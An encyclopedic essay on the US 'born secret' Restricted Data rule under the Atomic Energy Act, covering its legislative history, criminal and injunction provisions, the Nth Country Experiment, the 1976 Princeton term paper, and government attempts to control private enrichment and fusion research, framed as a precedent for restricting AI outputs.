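# Nuclear restricted data and the "born secret" rule as a precedent for withholding narrow knowledge from AI outputs

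## What restricted data is and how the law controls it

Restricted Data is the United States legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them. Information belongs to it from the moment someone works it out, whether in a government laboratory or a public library, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Artificial intelligence has revived the question of whether a government may withhold a narrow class of knowledge no matter who derives it. It also raises the question of whether such a rule would work for an AI system that people can ask about anything.

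The AI systems at issue are language models, programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and then produce text in reply to a question or an instruction. This learning, called training, produces a set of numbers, the model weights, that determine how the model responds. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let the public use the model only remotely. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and the developer can then no longer control their use. Developers also run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on requests and answers to detect dangerous ones.

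### Ordinary classification and Restricted Data

Most American government secrets are classified under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526. *Violations*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, gives this order as the source of the requirements and sanctions for what officials call National Security Information. To classify information under the order, an authorized official must examine it, find that it falls within one of the order's subjects and that its release could damage national security, and mark it confidential, secret or top secret. The government must also own the information, have produced it, or control it. Unless an official has made this decision, the information is not classified, however sensitive it may be.

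The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines a subject, and all data on that subject are automatically Restricted Data unless officials take them out of the category. The House Committee on Government Operations explained in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that only the subject matter counts, whatever the source. Arvin Quist concludes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government therefore has no power to put information into the category, only to release it. He also notes that the Act never states that Restricted Data are "classified"; readers have to infer this from the provisions on declassifying them. Congress did not set levels of secrecy for Restricted Data either. The Department of Energy borrowed the three levels of the ordinary classification system, so a document can be marked "RD-Secret".

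According to Quist, the rationale for this unusual rule is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately, even before an official hears of it. Government lawyers made the same argument in court in 1979, saying that Congress wanted to prevent anyone from disclosing sensitive information before the United States had a chance to assess it.

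### The making of the 1946 Act

Physicists began the secrecy themselves. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, was urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. This first attempt failed because Szilard could not reach an agreement with the French group and some Americans saw no need for secrecy. But by June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors kept their claim to priority because the journals would eventually publish the papers under their original dates.

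Quist thinks that this voluntary system made a difference. The Americans withheld a paper with a measurement on carbon, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and spent the rest of the war on a design that needed heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the silence also alerted the Soviets. The House Committee on Government Operations repeats the historian David Holloway's account of Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who looked through American and British journals early in 1942. He found nothing on nuclear fission, and the leading researchers' names had disappeared from print. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working in secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

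The Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the bomb, went much further than the physicists had and kept even its own existence secret. In *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, Quist traces the origin of "born classified" to the project. Everything in it was secret from the start, and nobody gave much thought to what deserved secrecy until near the end of the war, when officials had to consider what to release. The first large release, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, was the Smyth Report, an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described the organization of the project and the scientific principles behind the bomb in general terms. Technical specifications stayed secret, including the basic physical properties of the heavy elements.

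Congress then had to set peacetime rules. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the debate in an essay that the House committee commissioned and printed as an appendix. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced on December 20, 1945 leaned toward openness. Its "Dissemination of Information" section left basic science free and allowed controls only on "related technical information", by which the drafters meant the processes and techniques for reaching a result. Many prominent physicists wanted at least this much freedom; Enrico Fermi warned that without free research the United States would lose its scientific lead.

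Over almost four months of hearings, McMahon's committee moved the other way. News broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and the distinction between science and technique proved unworkable. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, also told the senators about weaknesses in the Espionage Act, the existing law against spying. One of these bears directly on the born secret rule, because the Act did not stop anyone from communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered for themselves. In April 1946 the committee renamed the section "Control of Information", dropped the distinction, and created the single category of Restricted Data.

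Members of the House of Representatives proposed harsher amendments, including ones to require a unanimous vote of the new atomic agency before it could release anything and to return the whole program to the military for five years. Most of the harsher amendments failed, but a motion to send the bill back to committee was defeated by only nine votes. The bill became law on August 1, 1946.

The senators conceded in their report on the bill that other nations "can and will discover" the secrets independently, since "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". They adopted the rule anyway to gain time for American research to move ahead, though the protection would weaken every day.

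### The definition in 1946 and 1954

The 1946 Act defined restricted data as "all data" on three subjects: making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and generating power from that material. Data left the category only when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, determined that publishing them would not adversely affect "the common defense and security".

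By 1953 American companies wanted to build reactors and were pressing for access to the technology. Congress replaced the Act the following year. The definition now stands at section 2014(y) of title 42, among the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, and the current wording is still that of 1954. It has three branches:

- data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- data on the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium enriched in either of two isotopes, and any other material that the agency adds to the list;
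- data on the use of that material to produce energy.

Data that officials have declassified or removed under section 2162 fall outside.

The revision made few changes to the definition. Congress added "design" and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". Quist sees a larger change in the test for release. Officials could now declassify information if it could be published without "undue risk", whereas the old standard had forbidden any adverse effect. The new test left more room for judgment, and the government released a great deal under it over the following decades.

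The first branch extends even to a calculation on paper when two neighboring definitions are read together. "Design" includes drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data that bear on that information. "Research and development" includes "theoretical analysis, exploration, or experimentation". However, an "atomic weapon" does not include the means of transporting or propelling the device if that is a separate part, so the category can include a missile's warhead but not its engine.

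The definition has no condition about who produced or owns the data, and no exception for data already published.

### How the Act controls the data

The statute still refers to "the Commission", although Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Secretary of Energy now holds the power to declassify.

**Declassification.** Under Section 2161 of the U.S. Code, the agency must control Restricted Data so as to protect the common defense, but it should also encourage the exchange of scientific and technical information. These aims are hard to reconcile. Under Section 2162, the agency must determine from time to time which data can be published without undue risk, and it must keep the rest under continuous review. If data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense decide jointly, and the President resolves any disagreement.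 The two departments can also remove such data from the Restricted Data category without making them public, if the data can be adequately protected as defense information. Officials call these data Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because they are still secret. The departments may later return information about weapon design to the Restricted Data category.

This procedure is little help to authors who do not know which side of the line their work falls on. Paul McCloskey, a California congressman who followed the subject closely, told the House subcommittee that he agreed with the Department of Energy that it could not review private citizens' work in advance and still do its basic job.

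**The offenses.** Four provisions of the current code deal with passing on or acquiring the data.

| Section of title 42 | Who can commit the offense | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a), communication | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or unlawfully | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and, with a shorter term, a fine of $100,000 |
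| 2274(b), communication | The same | Reason to believe that the data will serve one of those ends | Ten years in prison and a fine of $50,000 |
| 2275, acquisition | Anyone | The same intent as in 2274(a) | The same as in 2274(a) |
| 2277, disclosure | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff, and anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and that the recipient has no authorization | A fine of $12,500 and no prison term |

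Section 2274 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, is the most important section for anyone outside the government. It covers telling even one other person, as well as attempting or conspiring to do so. For the lesser offense, the prosecution does not have to prove that the speaker wished for any harm. It has to show only that the speaker had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States or to give another country an advantage. For either offense, that country need not be an enemy.

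Congress has revised the penalties several times. In 1969 it removed the death penalty for the more serious offense. In 1999 it raised the fine for the lesser offense from $10,000 to $500,000. A year later it cut the fine to $50,000 and backdated the cut to the day of the increase, which suggests that the extra zero was a mistake. The government's official copy of the law from September 2024 lists $50,000.

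Section 2277 applies to people in positions of trust. It requires no harmful purpose or expectation of harm, which may explain its light penalty. The fine was $2,500 until 1999 and is $12,500 in the official copy of the U.S. Code from March 2026. A private person who has never worked in the program and conspires with nobody cannot commit this offense. The relevant provision for independent derivation, meaning work done without access to classified sources, is therefore section 2274. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a case under it.

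In the official copy of March 2026, section 2280 of the U.S. Code, *Injunction proceedings*, lets the government seek a court order before an offense occurs. If the agency judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court to prohibit the violation. If the agency shows that the person has committed the act or is about to, the court may grant a temporary or permanent injunction.

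Section 2280 applies to every provision of the Act and every regulation under it, most of which have nothing to do with speech. Applied to section 2274, however, it permits a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, but when the government sought one against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, the judge granted it. In a 1980 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, the law professor Mary Cheh found no evidence that Congress realized the government might use section 2280 to stop a newspaper or magazine. The House Committee on Government Operations reprinted her article with its report.

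### A note on a tank and a note on a bomb

Suppose a retired engineer with no security clearance, who has never worked for the government, writes two notes using only library books and her own arithmetic. One proposes better armor for a tank, and the other a design for an atomic bomb. She wants to e-mail both to a friend.

Officials cannot classify the tank note, because it belongs to her. An executive order that President Carter issued in 1978 expressly barred officials from classifying the product of private research that drew on no classified information unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order has the same effect, because it requires that the government own, produce or control what it classifies. Other laws might still apply to her, such as export controls, or a secrecy order if she applied for a patent.

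Even a hostile purpose does not necessarily change this. Before the United States entered World War II, a man named Heine compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogs, trade journals and conversations with exhibitors at the New York World's Fair, and sent them to Germany. A federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because everything in the reports came from sources lawfully open to anyone.

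If the Act covers private work at all, the bomb note is Restricted Data from the moment she writes it, even if nobody else has seen or marked it. Writing it is not a crime, since the Act does not forbid anyone to generate such data. If she sends it with reason to believe that it will help a foreign country, she risks ten years in prison, or life if she sends it in order to help that country. The Attorney General can ask a judge to stop her before she sends it.

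If she has no such intent and no reason to expect such a use, though, section 2274 does not cover her e-mail, and section 2277 does not apply to her. The note can be Restricted Data even though sharing it is no offense. Quist reads the Act as a bar on passing the data to any unauthorized person, and he can imagine a private author being forbidden to keep her own work because she lacks a clearance. Cheh, however, thought that the agencies had no authority to impose clearance rules on private data, even if the Act covered such data, and that only the offenses modeled on the Espionage Act could apply. The text of section 2274 supports Cheh's view on criminal liability, because both of its offenses depend on the speaker's state of mind.

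Using only library books helps the engineer less than it helped Heine. The House Committee on Government Operations surveyed the court decisions on when a government secret becomes public and found no general rule. Information probably stops being secret once the government officially publishes it. A federal appeals court decided in 1975, in a case about a book on the Central Intelligence Agency, that a leak does not have the same effect, although the judges allowed that some facts might circulate so widely that confirmation would add nothing. Even when separate facts are public, a court may treat a compilation that reveals more than any one of them as new information. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for press organizations, told the subcommittee that he would favor an amendment to exempt whatever the public already knows, however it learned it. The definition in the current code has no such exemption.

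### Whether Congress meant to cover private work

The government's best evidence is the text of the statute. The phrase "all data" covers data no matter who produced it, and section 2274 applies to people who hold the data lawfully as well as to thieves. Congress also opened the U.S. Code's list of definitions with an instruction to construe its intent from the words of the definitions, which favors a literal reading. Quist adds an argument from section 2162, which provides for removing information about other nations' atomic programs from the category. That information would not need to be removed unless it had been Restricted Data to begin with, so Congress cannot have confined the category to what the American government produced.

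Some of the legislative history also supports reading the Act to cover private work. Patterson had told the senators in 1946 that existing law left private discoveries uncontrolled, and the Restricted Data provisions came out of the same hearings. In July 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, wrote to the Commission about what he called the censorship of "off-project" development. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic work, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he admitted that there were difficulties in applying the Act to private activities, and he suggested that Congress remove the doubt, perhaps by adding words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which did nothing, and the 1954 Act does not contain those words either. Congress may have thought them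 unnecessary, or it may never have given private data much thought.

Hewlett's essay makes the second explanation quite plausible. He found that the Commission relied on the born secret reading throughout its existence, from 1946 to 1975, though it almost never used the term. It applied this reading even to information "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". Genuinely private data hardly arose in the 1950s, because companies could work with Restricted Data only under contracts or access agreements that bound them to the Commission's security rules. That changed in 1960, when several firms proposed their own research on enriching uranium. Hewlett therefore gives good evidence of what the Commission believed. He also establishes that members of Congress in 1946 cared far more about control than about openness, but this does not show that they made a decision about private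 authors.

Cheh argued the opposite. She granted that the definition is broad enough to include private data, but she found considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information that the government owned and controlled. When legislators did consider private work, they seem to have been thinking of scientists' publications. In 1954 the Joint Committee also refused the Commission's request to delete a clause that limits the Commission's power over information to what the Act or another law grants. Cheh then cited *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision about a man who lost his job over secret accusations. Under its rule of interpretation, courts should not read a statute to authorize something of doubtful constitutionality unless Congress has clearly said so.

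She doubted that the broad reading was constitutional because the category covers harmful, helpful and innocuous data alike, and she thought only a small amount of privately developed atomic information could cause serious harm. She also rejected the argument that explaining how to build a weapon is equivalent to handing one over. She thought a rule based on that argument would be hard to confine, since it could extend to the formulas of many chemicals and to accounts of how terrorists or kidnappers operate.

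The statute's wording alone seems to favor the government, and the provision on foreign programs is hard to explain away. Cheh's case depends mostly on the constitutional doubt. If that doubt is serious, a court has good reason to demand a clearer statement than Congress gave in 1946 or 1954. No appeals court has decided the question. The judge in the Progressive case did not address the born secret reading by name, although the House Committee on Government Operations thought his decision could be seen as tacitly accepting it.

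The committee took no position because the documents from the magazine's case had not arrived when it had to finish. The Restricted Data section of its 1980 report has a heading for findings and recommendations but contains none. The committee published the facts it had gathered and promised a later report. Officials today must follow regulations as well as the statute. Since 1998, Department of Energy regulations have required the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department classifies private information as Restricted Data.

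The government has rarely had to prove its reading of the Act, because people usually comply. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed, according to Quist. Thirty years later the Department of Energy told the House subcommittee that the born secret concept was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war, and that the Act's enforcement provisions did not need a major overhaul. McCloskey called the law illusory. At a hearing in March 1980 he asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether the department's key weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases". When McCloskey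 suggested that the department was trying to deter scientists from speaking, Fygi said that this might describe a result, but not "any deliberate policy".

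## Atomic bomb designs worked out from open sources

The senators who wrote the 1946 Act expected other nations to work out the secrets of the atomic bomb for themselves. Americans soon began to test how far an outsider could get. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes seminars that a group of physicists in Pennsylvania held on the prewar fission literature and the Smyth Report. None of them was an expert in the topics, as the test required.

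Two later attempts went as far as designing a bomb. In the 1960s a government weapons laboratory asked three newly qualified physicists to design one from unclassified sources, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate wrote a bomb design as a term paper. People often cite both as proof that nuclear secrecy is useless.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons. American analysts were writing about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other countries would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to find out how hard it would be for a newcomer to design one.

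Historians still know little about how Livermore's managers came to sponsor the Nth Country Experiment, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified government records. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits Pentagon officials with the idea. The *Guardian* once called the experiment an Army project, but Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003), written for the Archive, pointed out that Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

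The weapons designer James Frank coordinated the project's technical questions. His *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) reprints the rules the participants received at the start. They were to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The device had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, but nobody told them how powerful that was.

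Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who began half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his Army service, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year. All three had earned doctorates in 1964, in fields far from weapons. Dobson had studied atomic physics, Pipkorn solids under high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. For his interview, Selden tried to recall everything he knew about nuclear physics, and he found it strange that the interviewer did not mind that he knew so little.

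Dobson had taught himself some nuclear physics for his thesis, and Selden had taken a one-semester course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) therefore goes too far in describing the three as postdocs "with no nuclear knowledge". When asked later whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, saying that Livermore hired selectively and that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

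Anything the participants in the Nth Country Experiment worked out about bomb design would be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so they needed "Q" clearances, which give access to such data, before they had produced any. They also had to avoid seeing anyone else's classified work. They kept classified notebooks and had to be able to identify every open source they used. They submitted all substantive questions in writing to a committee of Livermore staff. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that this was because an expert's raised eyebrow could have given something away.

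The committee also acted as the imaginary country's technical staff. If the physicists specified an experiment or a calculation, the committee supplied a result based only on techniques in the open literature, but it volunteered nothing. Frank compared its members to the New Englander who tells a tourist that yes, this road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

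Dobson and Selden were not perfectly isolated, and they recorded every hint they could remember. They had gone to open houses at the laboratory and a lecture on its weapons, but had learned nothing useful. Colleagues' chance remarks were harder to ignore, because they knew the speakers were experts. Once a secretary rushed around collecting notices of a talk, which had apparently gone out before anyone declassified them. The physicists gathered from the commotion that the subject was important to the laboratory, much as Flyorov had drawn his conclusion from what was missing from American journals.

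Livermore had planned for one year. The physicists had a first complete design in December 1965 and submitted the full report on their final design a year later. By then they had spent about three person-years on the work. Dobson and colleagues estimated that almost half of this went into the final report and other documentation. They kept underestimating the work that remained, and at one stage expected to finish in "a month or two". They wrote that if they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted a design based on what they understood at the end of 1965.

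They could also have submitted a design for a different type of weapon much sooner, but they chose the harder problem, partly because it appealed to them. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, said that a real government might care more about quick results.

Nobody built the device. The laboratory held a hypothetical test on April 10, 1967, when its staff told the designers to assume the device had been detonated and gave them the results. The committee celebrated the arrival of a sixth nuclear power with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

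Eby and Germain were more reserved. Their detailed calculations, which used computer codes the three physicists did not have, differed from some of the team's figures. They thought confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". The designers believed their bomb was credible without a test. These judgments are compatible, because a bomb can be likely to explode even if its designers have poor grounds for predicting its yield.

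### What the government released

Dobson and Selden spent much of the following year briefing the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, Los Alamos and others on their work. The audience needed clearances for weapon design and had to phrase questions so as not to reveal anything classified to the speakers. The only unclassified facts were that the experiment had relied entirely on unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Almost everything else about it was Secret Restricted Data.

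The Department of Energy released part of Frank's summary in 1995 at the request of the National Security Archive. The released text includes the operating rules, the participants' biographies, and many of their reflections on the work. The department removed most of the design and the conclusions about how feasible it was. It also withheld the bibliography, although every work in it was unclassified. The likely reason is that a compilation of the useful works from a large literature would save a newcomer months of reading.

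The 1969 report on the briefings, which the Archive published in 2025, has even heavier cuts. It is missing the answers to many of the officials' questions, including what information the physicists, given what they now knew, would tell their spies to steal. The physicists' own full report remains unpublished. The National Nuclear Security Administration told a requester that it had located a copy but that declassification would take "quite a long time", according to correspondence posted on MuckRock, a website for public records requests.

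### The Princeton term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton junior who needed a good grade, decided to design an atomic bomb from public information. He was taking a seminar on arms control with Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. "If I could design a bomb," he wrote, "almost any intelligent person could." He wanted to show the government that it had to guard plutonium better.

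Dyson agreed to advise Phillips but said he would provide no classified information. Phillips therefore relied on declassified books and reports and on his own derivations from basic physics. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, part of the design was a shrewd guess. By his own account, repeated in a short Princeton Alumni Weekly item, Phillips also got help on one problem by telephoning a chemical company.

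Dyson gave the paper an A. According to Lange, he and Phillips then gladly went to the press because they thought their conclusion, that no real secrets were left, would have no effect unless the public heard it. French and Pakistani callers asked for copies, and Phillips refused.

People at Princeton argued for months over whether the bomb would work. Dyson was a distinguished physicist, so his good opinion is some evidence for the design, but a grade is much weaker evidence than the calculations at Livermore.

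Many accounts add that the government suppressed the paper. Time reported that the paper "had to be classified" because the public material became top secret once Phillips had assembled it. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, two Princeton researchers who study how the law applies to AI, write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, but they name no order or letter. According to Xataka On's *A Princeton Student Wrote a Paper in 1977*, the FBI confiscated the paper. Lange mentions neither classification nor confiscation.

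The story seems to have been exaggerated as it was retold. In Time's account, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, whereas in Lange's they telephoned and Phillips politely turned them down. The legal claim is also imprecise, because on the government's reading of the Act, the paper was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips wrote it, so officials had no need to classify it. They could have told him it was Restricted Data or asked him to hand over his copies. But for a private person like Phillips, sharing it would have been a crime only if he had the state of mind that section 2274 requires.

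A letter from the government to Phillips or Princeton would settle the matter. Unless one is found, it is reasonable to think officials may have treated the paper as Restricted Data, but not to state as fact that they classified or seized it.

### Having a design and having a weapon

The Livermore result is good evidence that competent physicists can produce a plausible fission bomb design without classified information. If Phillips's design was sound, his paper suggests that the necessary talent may be more common than Frank believed. Neither case is evidence that the designers could have built a bomb.

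Frank wrote that a country that wants nuclear weapons has to solve two technical problems, producing the fissile material and designing the device. The experiment ignored production. According to an appendix to his summary, the material was the major expense, with a typical estimate of $60 million for the plants to make it and about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design took three physicists, two of them part-time. Phillips had no plutonium, and he concluded that the government should protect it, which is not an argument against secrecy. Burr and the Archive also regard access to material as the most significant barrier to proliferation, a view that has returned in debates about what users of AI systems could do.

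Under the rules at Livermore, the physicists also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment did not test manufacturing. Frank was skeptical of the postwar belief that someone could pass on the secret of the bomb "on a few pieces of paper", because he thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. The Archive connects his remark to what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. Dobson and Selden designed a bomb without such colleagues, so tacit knowledge may matter less for design than Frank implied. Their success does not show how much it matters for manufacturing.

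The physicists also had reliable help that a real newcomer would lack. When they asked for an experiment, the Livermore staff gave them a competent answer, whereas a real country would have to build the equipment and might misread the result. At the end, specialists with long experience of real weapons judged the design. Without them, the physicists would have had only their own confidence to rely on, and Eby and Germain thought some of it was misplaced. In some respects, though, the experiment was harder than a real weapons program. The physicists worked in a tiny group and could not defend their ideas in conversation with other specialists, whereas a determined government would assign more people and let them talk.

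The experiment's success in the 1960s is poor evidence about what secrecy achieved in the 1940s. Dobson and his colleagues knew from the start that an atomic bomb could work. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off, and that no other disclosure could have told the world's scientists more. Dobson's group also had two decades of open publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics, some of which existed only because the government had released the information.

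It may not extend to more advanced weapons either. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. They added that they had felt much the same about fission bombs early in the project, so further study might change their minds.

### Secrecy as a way to gain time

Defenders of secrecy can argue that it slows people down, even if it does not stop them from working out a design. The senators made this argument in 1946, and the judge accepted it in the Progressive case.

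The Livermore experiment gives this argument some support, because a task the managers expected to take one year took nearly three. But secrecy explains only part of the delay. The physicists worked part-time for long stretches, spent many months on documentation and chose a difficult type of weapon. Nobody ran a second team with access to classified reports, so how much time those reports would have saved is unknown. The physicists said they could have submitted a design after about a year and a half. A larger team working full-time would probably have needed less time.

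How much such a delay matters depends on what else the bomb-maker still needs. A country that has to build reactors and processing plants can work on the design in the meantime, so an extra year of design work may not postpone its first bomb. For a terrorist group that has stolen material, the design could be one of the last things it needs, and each extra month gives the authorities more time to find the group. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, both Dobson and Selden worried about this possibility. Selden, who had become a weapons designer and later chief scientist of the Air Force, thought terrorists could succeed if they were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

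Secrecy also limits the number of people who can succeed, because without freely available bomb designs, a group needs someone able to derive one. The National Security Archive, which works to get government records released, has appealed against the redactions in the 1969 report, but it finds it hard to fault the judgment that weapon design information deserves special protection.

The case for keeping bomb designs secret is therefore strongest where a small group might obtain ready-made fissile material. A country starting from nothing would find it harder to produce the material than to design the bomb, so secrecy about production methods may delay it longer than secrecy about design. Restricted Data also covers production methods, which companies had begun to research for commercial reasons.

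## Private enrichment and fusion research placed under classification

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium 235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a proportion only a little higher than that of natural uranium, while bombs need a much higher one. The American government enriched uranium in its own huge plants, but around 1960 several companies wanted to develop another method, the gas centrifuge, with their own money.

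Richard Hewlett, in his study for the House Committee on Government Operations, explains why the Atomic Energy Commission could not simply refuse. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the research that made the centrifuge attractive. If the Commission excluded American companies, they would fall behind in an export market that the government wanted them to win. But centrifuges might produce bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants.

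### Access permits

The Commission already had a way to share Restricted Data with companies, called the Access Permit Program. According to Quist, the Commission used its administrative powers to create the program in April 1955 because the 1954 Act did not expressly let companies see Restricted Data for commercial purposes. A permit holder could use data on the civil applications of atomic energy in its business. In return, it had to obtain security clearances for its staff, follow the Commission's security rules and submit a plan for protecting the data.

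A company with no interest in the government's data had no reason to accept this bargain. The Commission's staff noticed the problem in 1960, when they proposed adding centrifuge technology to the program. They wanted each company to share its technical data with the Commission and license its inventions to the government in exchange for royalties, but a company that built a centrifuge without the Commission's help would not have to do either. The staff therefore changed the proposal, and the regulation that took effect on April 20, 1961, applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".

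Hewlett sees the born secret idea behind this change. The Commission implied that private research on centrifuges would inevitably generate Restricted Data and so bring the company under the Commission's rules.

The Commission also learned from permit applications who was working on what. The patent provisions of the 1954 Act also required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent within 90 days, and the Commissioner of Patents had to keep the Commission informed of all applications in the field.

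### The regulation that never took effect

By the autumn of 1963, the Commission's staff were worried about private work that the permits did not cover. Some companies had contracts abroad for nuclear devices. Others were developing products that had no nuclear purpose but would be useful for making bomb material, and many of their scientists had worked on the Commission's classified projects.

The staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, under which anyone who wanted to pass on privately developed Restricted Data would need a permit. The July 1964 draft was the first open statement of the Commission's view that Restricted Data included information from a person "even though he may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". The staff had also considered forbidding private persons to share or receive any centrifuge data, but dropped the idea because it would have raised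 most sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

The Commission approved Part 26 in March 1965 on condition that the staff consult the Department of Justice about its legal authority. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, was not convinced. He granted that the definition of Restricted Data, taken alone, could include private data. But controlling such data would have been a drastic step, and he would have expected Congress to mention it at the start of the Act, where it explained its other domestic controls. He also noted that the section on regulations to protect Restricted Data covers data that a person has "received" in connection with an activity authorized under the Act, and a company that works something out for itself has not received it.

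Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, found "substantial merit" in these arguments. He replied that Barrett had overlooked the circumstances of 1946, when the public was anxious to protect the secret of the bomb, and he relied on the Commission's general power to make regulations. After several meetings in 1966, Justice Department officials agreed that the draft would be adequate if the Commission removed the specific references to criminal penalties. The next version referred to injunctions instead.

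The Commission published the proposal in May 1967. The New York City Bar Association called the wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and thought the regulation unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union considered it a prior restraint. In 1964, when the Commission consulted the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented utilities and equipment makers, members had feared that the Commission would demand their trade secrets and then fail to keep them from competitors. The Commission revised the draft to meet these objections, but in 1968 even the Forum suggested asking Congress for clearer authority. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study, and Part 26 went no further.

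Barrett had the stronger argument, at least on clearances and permits. The general power Parks cited dated from 1953. Cheh found that Congress described it at the time as ordinary agency authority and said it did not expand the Commission's power to make rules backed by criminal penalties. A federal appeals court also decided in 1960 that the section Barrett cited applied only to the Commission's licensees.

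The Commission had meanwhile lost interest in helping private centrifuge research. By 1964 its own contractors were so far ahead of the companies that it seemed prudent to stop sharing data with them. In the mid-to-late 1960s, Quist writes, the Commission asked four companies with access permits to stop their research, and they complied. The Commission had no regulation on private data to enforce against them, but the companies would probably have struggled to show that their work was independent, because their permits gave them access to the Commission's data.

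### KMS Fusion

The next private project concerned fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Fusion supplies much of a hydrogen bomb's energy, and physicists have long hoped to control it to generate electricity. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, concluded from computer simulations that lasers might produce fusion in small pellets of fuel.

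The government funded the work before private investors did. According to the magazine Scienceline, the Commission sent Brueckner to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968 but showed no interest in the ideas he brought back, so he had to get money for theoretical studies from the Department of Defense. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) records a slightly different recollection, in which the Commission itself gave Brueckner a grant. Brueckner then took his results to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries, a Michigan company for which Brueckner was already a consultant.

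Brueckner had also known how a hydrogen bomb works since 1953, when he was a consultant at Los Alamos. He told Wellerstein that this knowledge had in some way affected his early designs. A Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the idea of laser fusion, and Ray Kidder of the Livermore laboratory has maintained that scientists there were studying it by about 1960. Brueckner said he had known nothing of this work. He may well have arrived at the idea separately, but he is a poor example of an outsider deriving an idea independently. As a former government consultant, he was more like the people in positions of trust whom section 2277 covers than a private citizen doing research in a library.

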